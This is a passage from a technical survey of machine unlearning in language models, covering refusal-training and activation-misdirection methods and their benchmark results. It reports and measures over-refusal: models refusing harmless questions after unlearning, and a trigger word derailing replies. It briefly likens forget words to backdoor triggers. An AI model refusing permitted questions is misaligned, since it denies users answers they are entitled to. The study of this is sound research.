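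IDK+AP preserves much more utility than IDK or DPO when the task is to forget real people. In the test with 20 people that Yuan and colleagues also used for entropy maximisation, IDK and DPO, each paired with a cross-entropy retain term, reduced utility on questions about other people from 0.61 to 0.00, while IDK+AP reduced it only to 0.53. All three methods were about equally good at forgetting. Utility is a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of its components is zero, so a score of 0.00 doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused every question.

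Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 64 to 62 per cent with all three methods, presumably because the test scores the model's choice among listed options and gives it no way to refuse. On TriviaQA, which asks for short open answers, accuracy fell from 51 per cent to 9 with DPO, 25 with IDK and 34 with IDK+AP. The AP loss therefore preserved the model's ability to answer questions about other people better than its ability to answer trivia questions.

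IDK+AP also depends on having enough retain data. When Yuan and colleagues used it to remove 10 per cent of TOFU's authors nine times in a row, the model's utility fell to nearly zero by the end. The model still answered questions about the remaining authors, but it got worse at questions about real authors and the world. Adding unrelated instructions to bring the retain set up to 2,000 examples largely prevented the decline.

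### Taking the target from a teacher

A fixed refusal gives training one right token at each position. In the language of distributions, the target is "one-hot", with probability 1 on a single token k and 0 on the rest. The KL divergence from a one-hot target δ_k to the model's prediction Q has only one non-zero term:

$$D(\delta_k\,\|\,Q)=1\cdot\log\frac{1}{Q(k)}=-\log Q(k)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, so a paper that trains "with KL towards a refusal string" is using the same forget loss as IDK.

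The alternative to a one-hot target is a soft target, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. UNDIAL, for example, makes one by editing the original model's predictions. The teacher model supplies the target, and the student model is trained on it. Training on a soft target moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, whereas a one-hot target keeps pushing the probability of a single token towards 1.

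The order of the two distributions matters more with a soft target. Suppose the teacher assigns probability 0.49 to "I" (as in "I don't know"), 0.49 to "Sorry" and 0.02 to the true answer. Here are two possible students.

| | "I" | "Sorry" | True answer | KL, teacher first | KL, student first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

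With the teacher first in the KL divergence, student B has the lower loss because it keeps both of the teacher's refusals likely, even though it gives the true answer 40 per cent of the time. With the student first, student A has the lower loss. It nearly always refuses, though in a single wording, which makes student-first KL appealing for forgetting. However, student-first KL cannot work with a one-hot refusal as the target, because it is infinite if the student gives any probability to another token.

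Methods differ in how they make the teacher. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a target by comparing two prompts. One presents the text as the work of an expert in the dangerous subject, and the other as the work of a novice. For each next token v after a text x, the target is

$$P_{\text{target}}(v\mid x)\;\propto\;P(v\mid x)\left(\frac{P(v\mid x,\text{novice})}{P(v\mid x,\text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

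where η sets the strength. Suppose only two continuations are possible, a correct technical term and a vague phrase, and the original model gives them 0.90 and 0.10. If the expert prompt gives 0.95 and 0.05, the novice prompt gives 0.30 and 0.70, and η is 1, the target is about 0.17 and 0.83. The student learns to write like someone who doesn't know the subject, which need not involve an explicit refusal. DUET works more directly. As *Unlearning That Lasts* describes it, DUET uses a prompt to steer the teacher towards refusing and then distils that behaviour into the student.

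Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, alter the teacher's internal workings and leave the prompt alone. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each position draw on earlier tokens. Each attention head scores the earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the vectors that stand for them. The teacher is a copy of the original model that divides the scores by a temperature τ in every head:

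$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V;\tau)=\text{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V are the head's query, key and value matrices, and d_k is the length of a key vector. At τ = 1, this is the ordinary model, and scores of 4, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At τ = 4, the weights are 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, so the head weights the most relevant token much less heavily.

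Raising the temperature harms factual recall more than grammar. Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the factual words in TOFU's answers, and found that the teacher's loss rose far more steeply on those words than on words such as "is" and "the". If τ is too high, the teacher loses its grammar too and writes gibberish, so they choose τ separately for each task. The student then learns from the teacher on the forget set, with the teacher first in the KL:

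$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASU}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi_{\theta_\tau}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here θ_τ is the smoothed teacher, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and y_{<t} is the part of the true answer before position t. Unlike IDK, Attention Smoothing therefore trains the model on what should follow each part of the true answer. It also works on ordinary passages, whereas IDK and DPO need a question for the model to refuse.

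Their results on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat are below, as percentages. Utility and forget efficacy are each the harmonic mean of several scores, and higher is better for both. Every method except IDK+AP has a cross-entropy retain term.

| Method | Utility, 1% forgotten | Utility, 5% | Utility, 10% | Forget efficacy, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.8 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| IDK | 66.9 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 58.8 |
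| DPO with refusals | 75.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| IDK+AP | 75.7 | 75.2 | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| Attention Smoothing | 76.8 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 |

IDK and DPO lose nearly all their utility once the forget set reaches 5 per cent, while IDK+AP and Attention Smoothing keep almost all of theirs. Attention Smoothing has the higher forget efficacy, possibly in part because the score includes the probability of the true answer's tokens, which refusal training tends to leave high. But Attention Smoothing's teacher has no particular tendency to refuse, and a fluent reply without the true facts may well contain false ones, so the objection to invented answers can apply to this method too.

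### JensUn

*Unlearning That Lasts* returns to a fixed refusal but changes the divergence. Its method, JensUn, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two distributions with their average M:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between P and Q is the same in either order. Because M is the average of P and Q, neither can give a token more than twice the probability that M gives it, so the JSD cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. For a refusal token with a probability of 0.001, the KL divergence from the one-hot target is 6.9 and the JSD is 0.69.

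The refusal is "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the original answer. The forget loss sums the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the model's prediction and the refusal token at each position. The retain loss is the JSD between the current model's predictions and the reference model's on the retain set, so the model learns to reproduce its earlier behaviour, including its mistakes.

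The case for JSD rests on a lemma about the gradient at the start of training. Let q be the current probability of the refusal token. Adding up the absolute sizes of the gradient over all the logits gives

$$\text{KL: }\;2(1-q)\qquad\qquad\text{JSD: }\;q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

At q = 0.001, the KL value is 2 × 0.999, or about 2.0, and the JSD value is 0.001 × 0.999 × log 1001, or about 0.007. The retain gradient is zero for both divergences at this point, because the current and reference models are still identical. KL therefore starts with a strong forget gradient and no retain gradient to oppose it, while JSD starts with a very weak forget gradient.

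| Probability of the refusal token | KL gradient | JSD gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

A model can begin to learn from so small a gradient partly because the gradient grows as the refusal becomes more likely, so early progress speeds up later progress. The optimiser probably matters more. JensUn trains with AdamW, whose steps depend little on the overall size of the gradient. At the first step the whole gradient comes from the forget loss, and AdamW scales it up to roughly the same step for JSD as for KL. The lemma therefore doesn't mean that JensUn's first steps are 290 times smaller.

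AdamW does not change the balance between forgetting and retaining within an update. For the same small drift in the model, the JSD retain gradient is about a quarter of the KL one. At q = 0.001, changing from KL to JSD therefore divides the forget gradient by about 290 but the retain gradient by only about 4, which makes the retain term about 70 times stronger relative to the forget term. At q = 0.5, the forget gradient also shrinks by a factor of about 4, so the balance is about the same with either divergence. Using JSD is thus like using KL with a retain weight that starts very high and falls as the model learns to refuse.

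The training curves fit this only loosely. Accuracy on the forget questions fell to zero within 100 steps. Over the first 50 steps, the retain loss rose from zero to about 0.2 and performance on the retain questions dropped. Both recovered by about step 175, so the retain term seems to repair early damage as well as prevent it. Peleg and colleagues, who include three of JensUn's designers, later wrote that the forget gradient dominates early in training, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier description of balanced gradients.

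*Unlearning That Lasts* tests JensUn on a new dataset, LPF (Less Prominent Facts), which has 100 forget questions on five historical events, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. A fact counts as remembered if the model reveals it in reply to any of 15 paraphrases of the question, whether or not three retain questions and their answers come first. A language model judges the replies. On ordinary instructions, the win rate compares the unlearned model's replies with the original model's, and 0.5 means that they are equally good. The table also covers RWKU, where the models had to forget ten famous people at once.

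| Method | LPF: facts remembered (%) | LPF: retain accuracy (%) | LPF: win rate | RWKU: questions answered (%) | RWKU: retain accuracy (%) | RWKU: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76 | 60.1 | 0.50 | 78.6 | 60.8 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 6 | 44.8 | 0.27 | 50.4 | 38.0 | 0.48 |
| DPO with refusals | 32 | 54.3 | 0.42 | 42.0 | 24.4 | 0.20 |
| KL to the refusal | 1 | 51.3 | 0.36 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
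| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 0.48 | 6.1 | 42.4 | 0.52 |

The LPF results are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the RWKU results, on direct questions, are for Phi-3 Mini. RWKU also has fill-in-the-blank questions, and JensUn cut the share the model could complete from 91.0 to 16.3 per cent. With 300 instructions, chance can move a win rate by about 0.03, so JensUn's 0.48 is no real sign of damage, but KL's 0.36 clearly is. JensUn did less well at protecting related knowledge on RWKU, where retain accuracy fell by nearly a third. When the number of people to forget doubled to 20 with the same settings, the model trained with JensUn still answered 16.9 per cent of the direct questions.

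Only the comparison with KL bears on the lemma, and it may make JSD look better than it is, because *Unlearning That Lasts* gives results for JensUn at five retain weights but for KL at only one. A higher weight might have offset some of KL's early imbalance, though by the calculation above, a weight high enough for the start of training would be far too high later. JensUn also resisted relearning better than the other methods.

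### JensUn++ and natural refusals

JensUn's win rate is measured on ordinary instructions, so it doesn't cover the model's replies to questions about the forgotten facts. Peleg and colleagues checked those replies on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and classed 77 per cent of them as gibberish. In one, the model began with "No", as if starting "No idea", then named a member of the band No Doubt. A likely cause is the training target, which repeats "No idea" and then breaks off, so the model never learns to finish a sentence and stop.

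JensUn++ (July 2026), the successor to JensUn, bases the refusal on the model's own replies. The researchers asked each model questions with no knowable answer, such as the currency of an invented country, and added "Unfortunately" to the start of its usual reply. For Llama, the resulting refusal was "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

JensUn++ also deals with the problem of a half-finished answer. For each forget example, it draws a number i and builds a sequence from the first i tokens of the true answer followed by the refusal. Half the time i is zero. Otherwise, its probability is proportional to 1/i, so for a three-token answer the chances of 1, 2 and 3 are about 27, 14 and 9 per cent. The loss is

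$$\mathcal{L}_f=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[\sum_t w_t\,\text{JSD}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\tilde y_{<t}),\;\delta_{\tilde y_t^{\text{target}}}\big)\right]$$

where ỹ is the mixed sequence. The target is the first token of the refusal at every position up to i + 1, and the rest of the refusal after that. With the Salem example and i covering "Bridget", the model learns to begin with "Unfortunately" straight after the question and also straight after "Bridget". The weights w_t put half the total on the first position and spread the other half evenly. The retain loss uses the same weights, which gives extra protection to the token that decides between an answer and a refusal.

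A further change controls the balance directly. At each step the method measures the gradients of the two losses with respect to the logits, g_f and g_r, and multiplies the forget loss by

$$\alpha=\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the forget gradient has size 0.4 and the retain gradient 0.1, α is 0.25 and the forget gradient shrinks to 0.1. Fixed weights then set the final ratio. The method skips this step when either loss is close to zero, since the rescaling would otherwise cancel the forget loss at the start, when the retain gradient is zero.

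Peleg and colleagues also studied how far forgetting and retention generalise. A forget set holds a limited number of facts, which the model has to forget however someone asks about them. The knowledge to retain is unlimited, so a retain set can only sample it. Their dataset, SUITE, covers four topics with 25 facts each. Direct questions name the topic and ask for a fact, while reverse questions state the fact and ask for the topic. Indirect questions, which appear only in the test, require the model to work out the topic from clues, such as "the disaster of January 1986" instead of the name of the space shuttle Challenger.

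After NPO training on direct questions alone to unlearn the Challenger disaster, the model still revealed 96 per cent of the facts in response to at least one form of question. The figure was 12 per cent for JensUn and 4 per cent for JensUn++. With SUITE's fuller training data, it fell to 12 per cent for NPO and to 0 for both JensUn and JensUn++. For NPO, changing the data made far more difference than changing the loss usually does.

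The next table shows the results after Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearned all four topics in sequence. A judge scored the quality of its replies against the original model's, and a score of 50 means they were about equal.

| Method | Facts remembered (%) | Gibberish on forget questions (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 | – |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 84.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
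| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 38.1 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 48.5 |

The gain in forgetting was much smaller on another model, Ministral-3-3B, where 4 per cent of the facts remained after JensUn and 3 per cent after JensUn++. The gain in readable replies was still large, with gibberish falling from 73 per cent to zero.

### Refusing harmless questions

Most papers infer over-refusal from a drop in utility, which also reflects wrong answers and poor writing. *Unlearning That Lasts* counts refusals directly. After unlearning LPF with JensUn, the model responded to 400 retain questions, each in ten phrasings. Of the 4,000 replies, 3.4 per cent were refusals and another 0.8 per cent repeated words from the refusal. About 88 per cent of the questions produced no refusal in any phrasing.

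The rate was 0.5 per cent for questions about other space missions, 2.8 per cent for subjects close to the Salem trials and 9.0 per cent for subjects close to the Cod Wars. The model had trained on these same questions as its retain set, so the rate for new questions in the same fields could be higher.

A single word can also trigger the problem. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". Several models trained to forget the Challenger disaster using only direct questions, including JensUn's, gave a wrong or meaningless reply. In their training data, "Challenger" had appeared only in questions to forget, so the word was a reliable cue that a question was one of these. The JensUn++ model correctly answered "L".

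SUITE removes such cues by adding harmless questions that share words or sentence patterns with the forget questions. For example, a question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres matches one about how many seconds the shuttle flew. Training on SUITE raised retain accuracy from 45.7 to 49.1 per cent for JensUn and from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent for gradient difference, compared with 51.1 per cent for the original model. SUITE therefore also helps methods that don't train refusals.

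As a further safeguard, JensUn++ sometimes puts a forget question and its refusal before a retain question in the training prompt, so the model learns to answer normally even after it has just refused something else. Peleg and colleagues gave the other methods the matched questions but not these prompts, which may account for some of JensUn++'s lead in retain accuracy.

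## How does representation misdirection make a model forget?

Representation misdirection acts on the activations inside the model, whereas suppression and refusal training both act on its output. It requires only texts about the subject to forget, not answers or refusals, so it suits WMDP, whose forget set contains no questions.

### From CUT to RMU

When Li and colleagues first released WMDP in March 2024, they called their method CUT, short for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. CUT used two kinds of prompt, one presenting the model as a novice in a dangerous subject and the other as an expert. Training moved the model's activations on forget texts in the direction found by subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones. ELM contrasts the same two kinds of prompt, but applies the contrast to the output probabilities.

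The aim was for the model to process hazardous text as a novice would. Further experiments by Li and colleagues showed that the novice direction was unnecessary. CUT worked because it increased the norm of the activations (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). They replaced the direction with a random vector of the same norm, got the same performance, and renamed the method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

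The two versions of the paper contain different results for Zephyr-7B. CUT lowered the model's biosecurity accuracy from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent and its MMLU score from 58.5 to 57.0. RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and MMLU from 58.1 to 57.1. The starting biosecurity scores probably differ because the benchmark changed from 4,157 questions to 3,668. According to release notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, the team fixed formatting and encoding problems in April 2024 and removed some of the cybersecurity questions. The starting MMLU scores also differ slightly, so the evaluation software may have changed too. Either way, a CUT score is a poor baseline for a method tested on the later questions.

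### The loss and the procedure

RMU trains on the sum of a forget loss and a retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-c\,u\|_2^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-h_t^{\text{ref}}\|_2^2\right]$$

Here h_t is the current model's activation vector for token t at one chosen layer, h_t^ref is the reference model's, and T is the number of tokens in the text. The vector u has length 1, so the coefficient c sets the length of the target. The second term, weighted by α, is the activation-matching retain loss that Li and colleagues use throughout.

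Suppose activations had only two entries, with u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 6.5. The target is then (5.2, 3.9) for every token of every forget text. A forget token with activation (1, −2) is at a squared distance of 4.2² + 5.9², or about 52, from the target. The gradient is proportional to the remaining distance, so it shrinks to zero as the activation approaches the target. RMU therefore has an end point, as UNDIAL does.

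To run RMU, the experimenter draws the entries of u at random between 0 and 1, rescales the vector to length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout training. At each step, the experimenter takes some forget texts and some retain texts, computes both losses at the chosen layer, and updates only that layer and the two below it. The loss doesn't depend on the layers above, which saves memory on large models. To remove two subjects, Li and colleagues alternate between them, with one update on biosecurity and the next on cybersecurity.

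Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at layer 7 of 32, with c = 6.5, α = 1,200 and 500 steps of four texts each. The two losses are on different scales, so the retain weight α is less extreme than it looks. A forget activation 6.5 away from its target adds about 42 to the loss. A retain activation, after weighting by α, adds as much if it moves by only 0.19.

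Keeping u fixed during training matters a great deal. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a method similar to RMU, in which the target is the original activation plus a random vector. Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score fell from 54.4 to 26.5 per cent with one fixed vector, but only to 53.1 per cent with a new vector at every step. With the changing vector, the activations also kept almost exactly the same direction as before. Random directions cancel out over many steps, so the average target is the original activation.

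The direction of RMU's "random" vector is not entirely random, because every entry is positive. Two such vectors drawn independently have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The switch from CUT to RMU showed that the novice direction was unnecessary, but it tested only a narrow range of alternatives.

### Why the later layers lose the answer

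Each layer of a language model reads the activations at every position, computes an update and adds it to them before the next layer runs. During ordinary training, the later layers learn to find particular information, such as which virus a passage is about, in particular directions of the activations. Once RMU has moved the activations of every token in the passage close to cu, these layers receive nearly the same input whichever virus the passage is about.

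Length probably matters because Zephyr, like most recent language models, rescales each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. Suppose the useful part of an activation has length 1, and training adds a part of length 6.5 at right angles to it. After rescaling, the useful part is only about 15 per cent as long as the whole vector. The later layers then receive a much fainter signal, which would explain why CUT's effect came from lengthening the activations.

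Dang and colleagues make the argument more formal. They assume that a forget token's activation ends up at cu + ε, where ε is a small random error. The logits for the next token are then approximately

$$\text{logits}\approx W\,g(cu)+W J\,\varepsilon$$

where g stands for all the layers above the chosen one, J for the derivative of g at cu, and W for the final step that turns activations into logits. The first term is the same for every forget text. Only the second varies with the text, and if ε is random, so is that variation.

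This explains why the model's answers would have little to do with the question. It does not explain low confidence, because the constant first term could strongly favour one token every time. To measure confidence, Dang and colleagues gave 3,260 WMDP questions to the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, let each model generate 30 tokens per question, and recorded the largest logit for each token. The original model's values were spread widely, while the RMU model's clustered around a lower value. This evidence is indirect because the maximum logit, like free energy, can change while every probability stays the same. Together with accuracy near chance, though, it is consistent with a model that no longer favours any particular answer.

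Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, connect RMU with the losses that act on the output. They consider a small random shift v in the activation z, with an average of zero and variance μ in each direction. If ℓ is the prediction loss on the forget text and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v[\ell(z+v)]\approx \ell(z)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H)$$

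where Tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives along each axis. With a single axis, a second derivative of 4 and a variance of 0.5, the shift adds 1 to the loss on average. By this argument, scrambling the activations raises the prediction loss on forget texts, which is also what gradient ascent and NPO do. RMU's shift is neither small nor zero on average, so the formula is at best a guide to the direction of the effect. They also compare the forget-set words to the hidden triggers of a backdoor attack, since a single one in a harmless question can disturb the reply.

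### Results on WMDP

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget texts with a loss that pushes the model towards random text and another that preserves its behaviour on ordinary text. SCRUB, originally designed for image classifiers, alternates between pushing the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and pulling them back towards the original's on the retain set. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to other data. Scores below are percentages, except for MT-Bench.

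| Model and method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, before unlearning | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
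| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 55.4 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, before unlearning | 74.8 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 54.7 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

RMU was the only method to bring scores on both target subjects close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and it lowered scores on the two general tests only slightly. The chemistry column helps to show how selective the methods are, because Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry. They weren't sure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. RMU left Zephyr's chemistry score unchanged, while the other methods lowered it by 4 to 12 points.

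The older methods were fairly weak baselines. Li and colleagues had to adapt them from other tasks, and for LLMU they cut each text to 200 characters. They did not test these methods on Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B because the methods had done poorly on Zephyr. NPO came out a month after WMDP, so the table does not compare RMU with it.

It is also a little uncertain how far the forgetting extends beyond the training texts. The biosecurity forget set includes the papers that specialists used to write the WMDP questions, so the questions often cover the same topics as the training texts. Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr on 122 biosecurity questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is reassuring about the more dangerous material, although the withheld questions were written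 through the same process and may depend on the same papers.

The activations changed as the loss was designed to change them. In Yi-34B, activations on forget texts grew abruptly longer after about 200 steps. Activations on harmless biology and computing texts, which Li and colleagues had left out of training, stayed about as long as in the original model. Length is a coarse check, though, since RMU still removed some harmless knowledge in both fields.

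### When a fixed coefficient fails

A value of c that works in one layer can be far too small in a later one, because activations tend to get longer with depth. Suppose c is 6.5 and two forget tokens have activations of length 5 and 60, both starting at right angles to u.

The first activation is at a squared distance of 67 from the target, and has to turn and increase slightly in length to reach it. The second is at a squared distance of 3,642 and has to shrink by almost 90 per cent. Three layers can learn fairly easily to add cu to every forget activation, since it is the same vector each time. But adding it turns the first activation by 52 degrees and the second by only 6. To get the second any closer to the target, the layers would have to cancel its original content, which differs from token to token.

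Dang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at each layer from the third to the last, with the target length c fixed at 6.5. RMU worked in layers 3 to 10, where the forget activations started shorter than c and grew towards it. From layer 11 onwards, the activations started longer than c, their length hardly changed during training, and the model forgot little. Later layers are also harder to disrupt. When the researchers added the same noise to an early activation in several models, it changed the output of deeper layers proportionally less.

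In the same experiments at layer 7, raising c aligned the forget activations more closely with u and made WMDP accuracy fall faster, but MMLU accuracy also fell significantly.

Adaptive RMU, from the same paper, scales the target to each forget text. It replaces c with a multiple of the activation's length in the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\,\big\|h(x)-\beta\,\|h^{\text{ref}}(x)\|\,u\big\|_2^2$$

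With β = 5, the value Dang and colleagues used for their reported results, the target has length 25 for an activation of length 5, and length 300 for an activation of length 60. Adding the target to the original activation now turns it by 79 degrees in both cases. (This β has nothing to do with the β in NPO.)

Adaptive RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy by an average of 13.1 per cent more than RMU in layers 3 to 10, and 15.6 per cent more in the later layers. For cybersecurity, the extra reductions were 3.6 and 9.6 per cent. The benefit is less clear at layer 7, where RMU already works well. Adaptive RMU scored 23.7 per cent on biosecurity and 26.5 on cybersecurity there, compared with 28.8 on both for RMU, but its MMLU score was also lower, at 55.0 instead of 56.8. The choice between them may therefore depend on whether a lower WMDP score matters more than protecting general ability.

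The comparison across layers is also somewhat unfair to RMU, which had to use c = 6.5 even where the activations were much longer. It shows that one value of c doesn't suit every layer, but a well-chosen c for each layer might have closed much of the gap. Adaptive RMU's practical advantage is that it needs less tuning. The experimenter still has to choose β by trial, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge, but the same β works across most layers. Both versions remain in use, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses them as its baselines.

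### Turning activations without a target

Representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the problem of length by having no target vector. Its forget loss is the cosine similarity between the current activation and the reference model's, with negative values counted as zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\max\left(0,\;\frac{h\cdot h^{\text{ref}}}{\|h\|\,\|h^{\text{ref}}\|}\right)\right]$$

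If the original activation is (3, 4), then (6, 8) has a loss of 1 because it points the same way, though it is twice as long. The loss is zero at (4, −3), which is at a right angle to the original, and also at (40, −30). To reach zero loss, an activation therefore has to turn by the same angle whatever its length, and its length doesn't have to change.

The loss starts at 1 and stops at zero, so it can't diverge. But before training the two activations are identical, so their cosine similarity is at its maximum, where the gradient is zero. In exact arithmetic, the forget loss would never change the model. Rounding errors presumably produce the first updates, since optimisers such as AdamW scale up very small gradients.

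RMU moves the activations for all forget texts towards one point, while rerouting only requires each activation to leave its old direction. Under rerouting, different texts can end up in different places, and the developer can't use the loss to choose what the model does with them. Zou and colleagues designed rerouting mainly to interrupt a chat model that has begun to write a harmful reply, so it is acceptable for the reply to break down into nonsense.

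### Changing selected features

RMU moves every entry of a forget activation, including entries that also matter for harmless text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduce Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (SRMU) in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*. SRMU is meant to concentrate the change on the entries (which they call features) that are most active on forget texts.

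SRMU first averages the activations over forget texts and over retain texts, giving vectors v_f and v_r. It then scores each feature. The best of the three formulas that Chen and colleagues tried was

$$I=\log\left(1+\frac{v_f}{v_r+\epsilon}\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant, and the scores are then divided by the largest one so that the top score is 1. The method also draws a vector V whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random. The forget loss is the squared distance from the activation to

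$$c_{\text{map}}\;V\odot I$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and c_map sets the overall size. The retain loss is the same as in RMU.

For example, suppose three features average 4, 1 and 1 on forget texts and 1, 1 and 4 on retain texts. Their raw scores are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.22, which become 1, 0.43 and 0.14. With V = (1, −1, 1) and c_map = 10, the target is (10, −4.3, 1.4). Training moves the first feature furthest from zero because it is much more active on forget texts than on retain texts.

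The target protects unimportant features less well than the word "selective" suggests. A feature with a score near zero has a target near zero, so the loss pushes its value towards zero instead of leaving it alone. Adding the change to the original activation would avoid this. The push towards zero seems to be weak, though. When Chen and colleagues set the whole target to zero, Zephyr-7B hardly changed, with a WMDP average of 53.9 per cent and an MMLU score of 58.4. That result also supports the view that RMU forgets by making activations longer.

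Chen and colleagues tested the methods with two kinds of retain text, Wikipedia articles and text from the same fields as the forget set. The words in the same-field text overlapped with the forget set by about 21 per cent in biology and 28 per cent in cybersecurity. For all three methods, they searched target sizes from 1 to 170. WMDP scores are average percentages over biosecurity and cybersecurity.

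| Method | WMDP, Wikipedia retain text | MMLU | WMDP, same-field retain text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

With Wikipedia as the retain text, SRMU leads RMU by about a point on WMDP and 0.2 on MMLU, which is too small to matter much. Its lead is substantial with retain text from the same field. However, its WMDP score of 37.7 per cent is still well above chance, and MMLU fell by 6 points, so Chen and colleagues are optimistic in saying that it "remains effective". Every method did worse on both measures with same-field text, which supports Li and colleagues' decision to use Wikipedia.

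Tests that removed parts of SRMU leave some doubt about which part helps. Chen and colleagues conclude that both the importance scores and the ±1 vector are necessary. Yet replacing the ±1 vector with one drawn between 0 and 1, as in RMU, gave almost the same result (27.6 per cent on WMDP and 56.7 on MMLU). Removing the importance scores lowered MMLU to 51.7, but it also made the target longer, since every feature then counted in full. The greater length could have caused the extra damage, and a fair test would have kept the length the same.

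### What the target vector does to other behaviour

If forgetting depends mainly on length, the developer can choose any direction. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues asked what happens when that direction already represents a concept in the model. They built on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts such as truthfulness or positive sentiment as directions in their activation space.

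To find a direction, they collected two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, such as true and false answers to the same questions. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and took its weights, rescaled to length 1, as the concept vector λ. They then used λ in one of two targets:

$$\text{addition: }\;h^{\text{ref}}+c\,\lambda\qquad\qquad\text{ablation: }\;h^{\text{ref}}-c\,(h^{\text{ref}}\cdot\lambda)\,\lambda$$

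If the original activation is (3, 4) and λ is (1, 0), addition with c = 5 gives a target of (8, 4). Ablation with c = 1 gives (0, 4), which removes the concept from the activation. Unlike RMU's target, both of these are computed from the original activation, so they keep some of the differences between forget texts.

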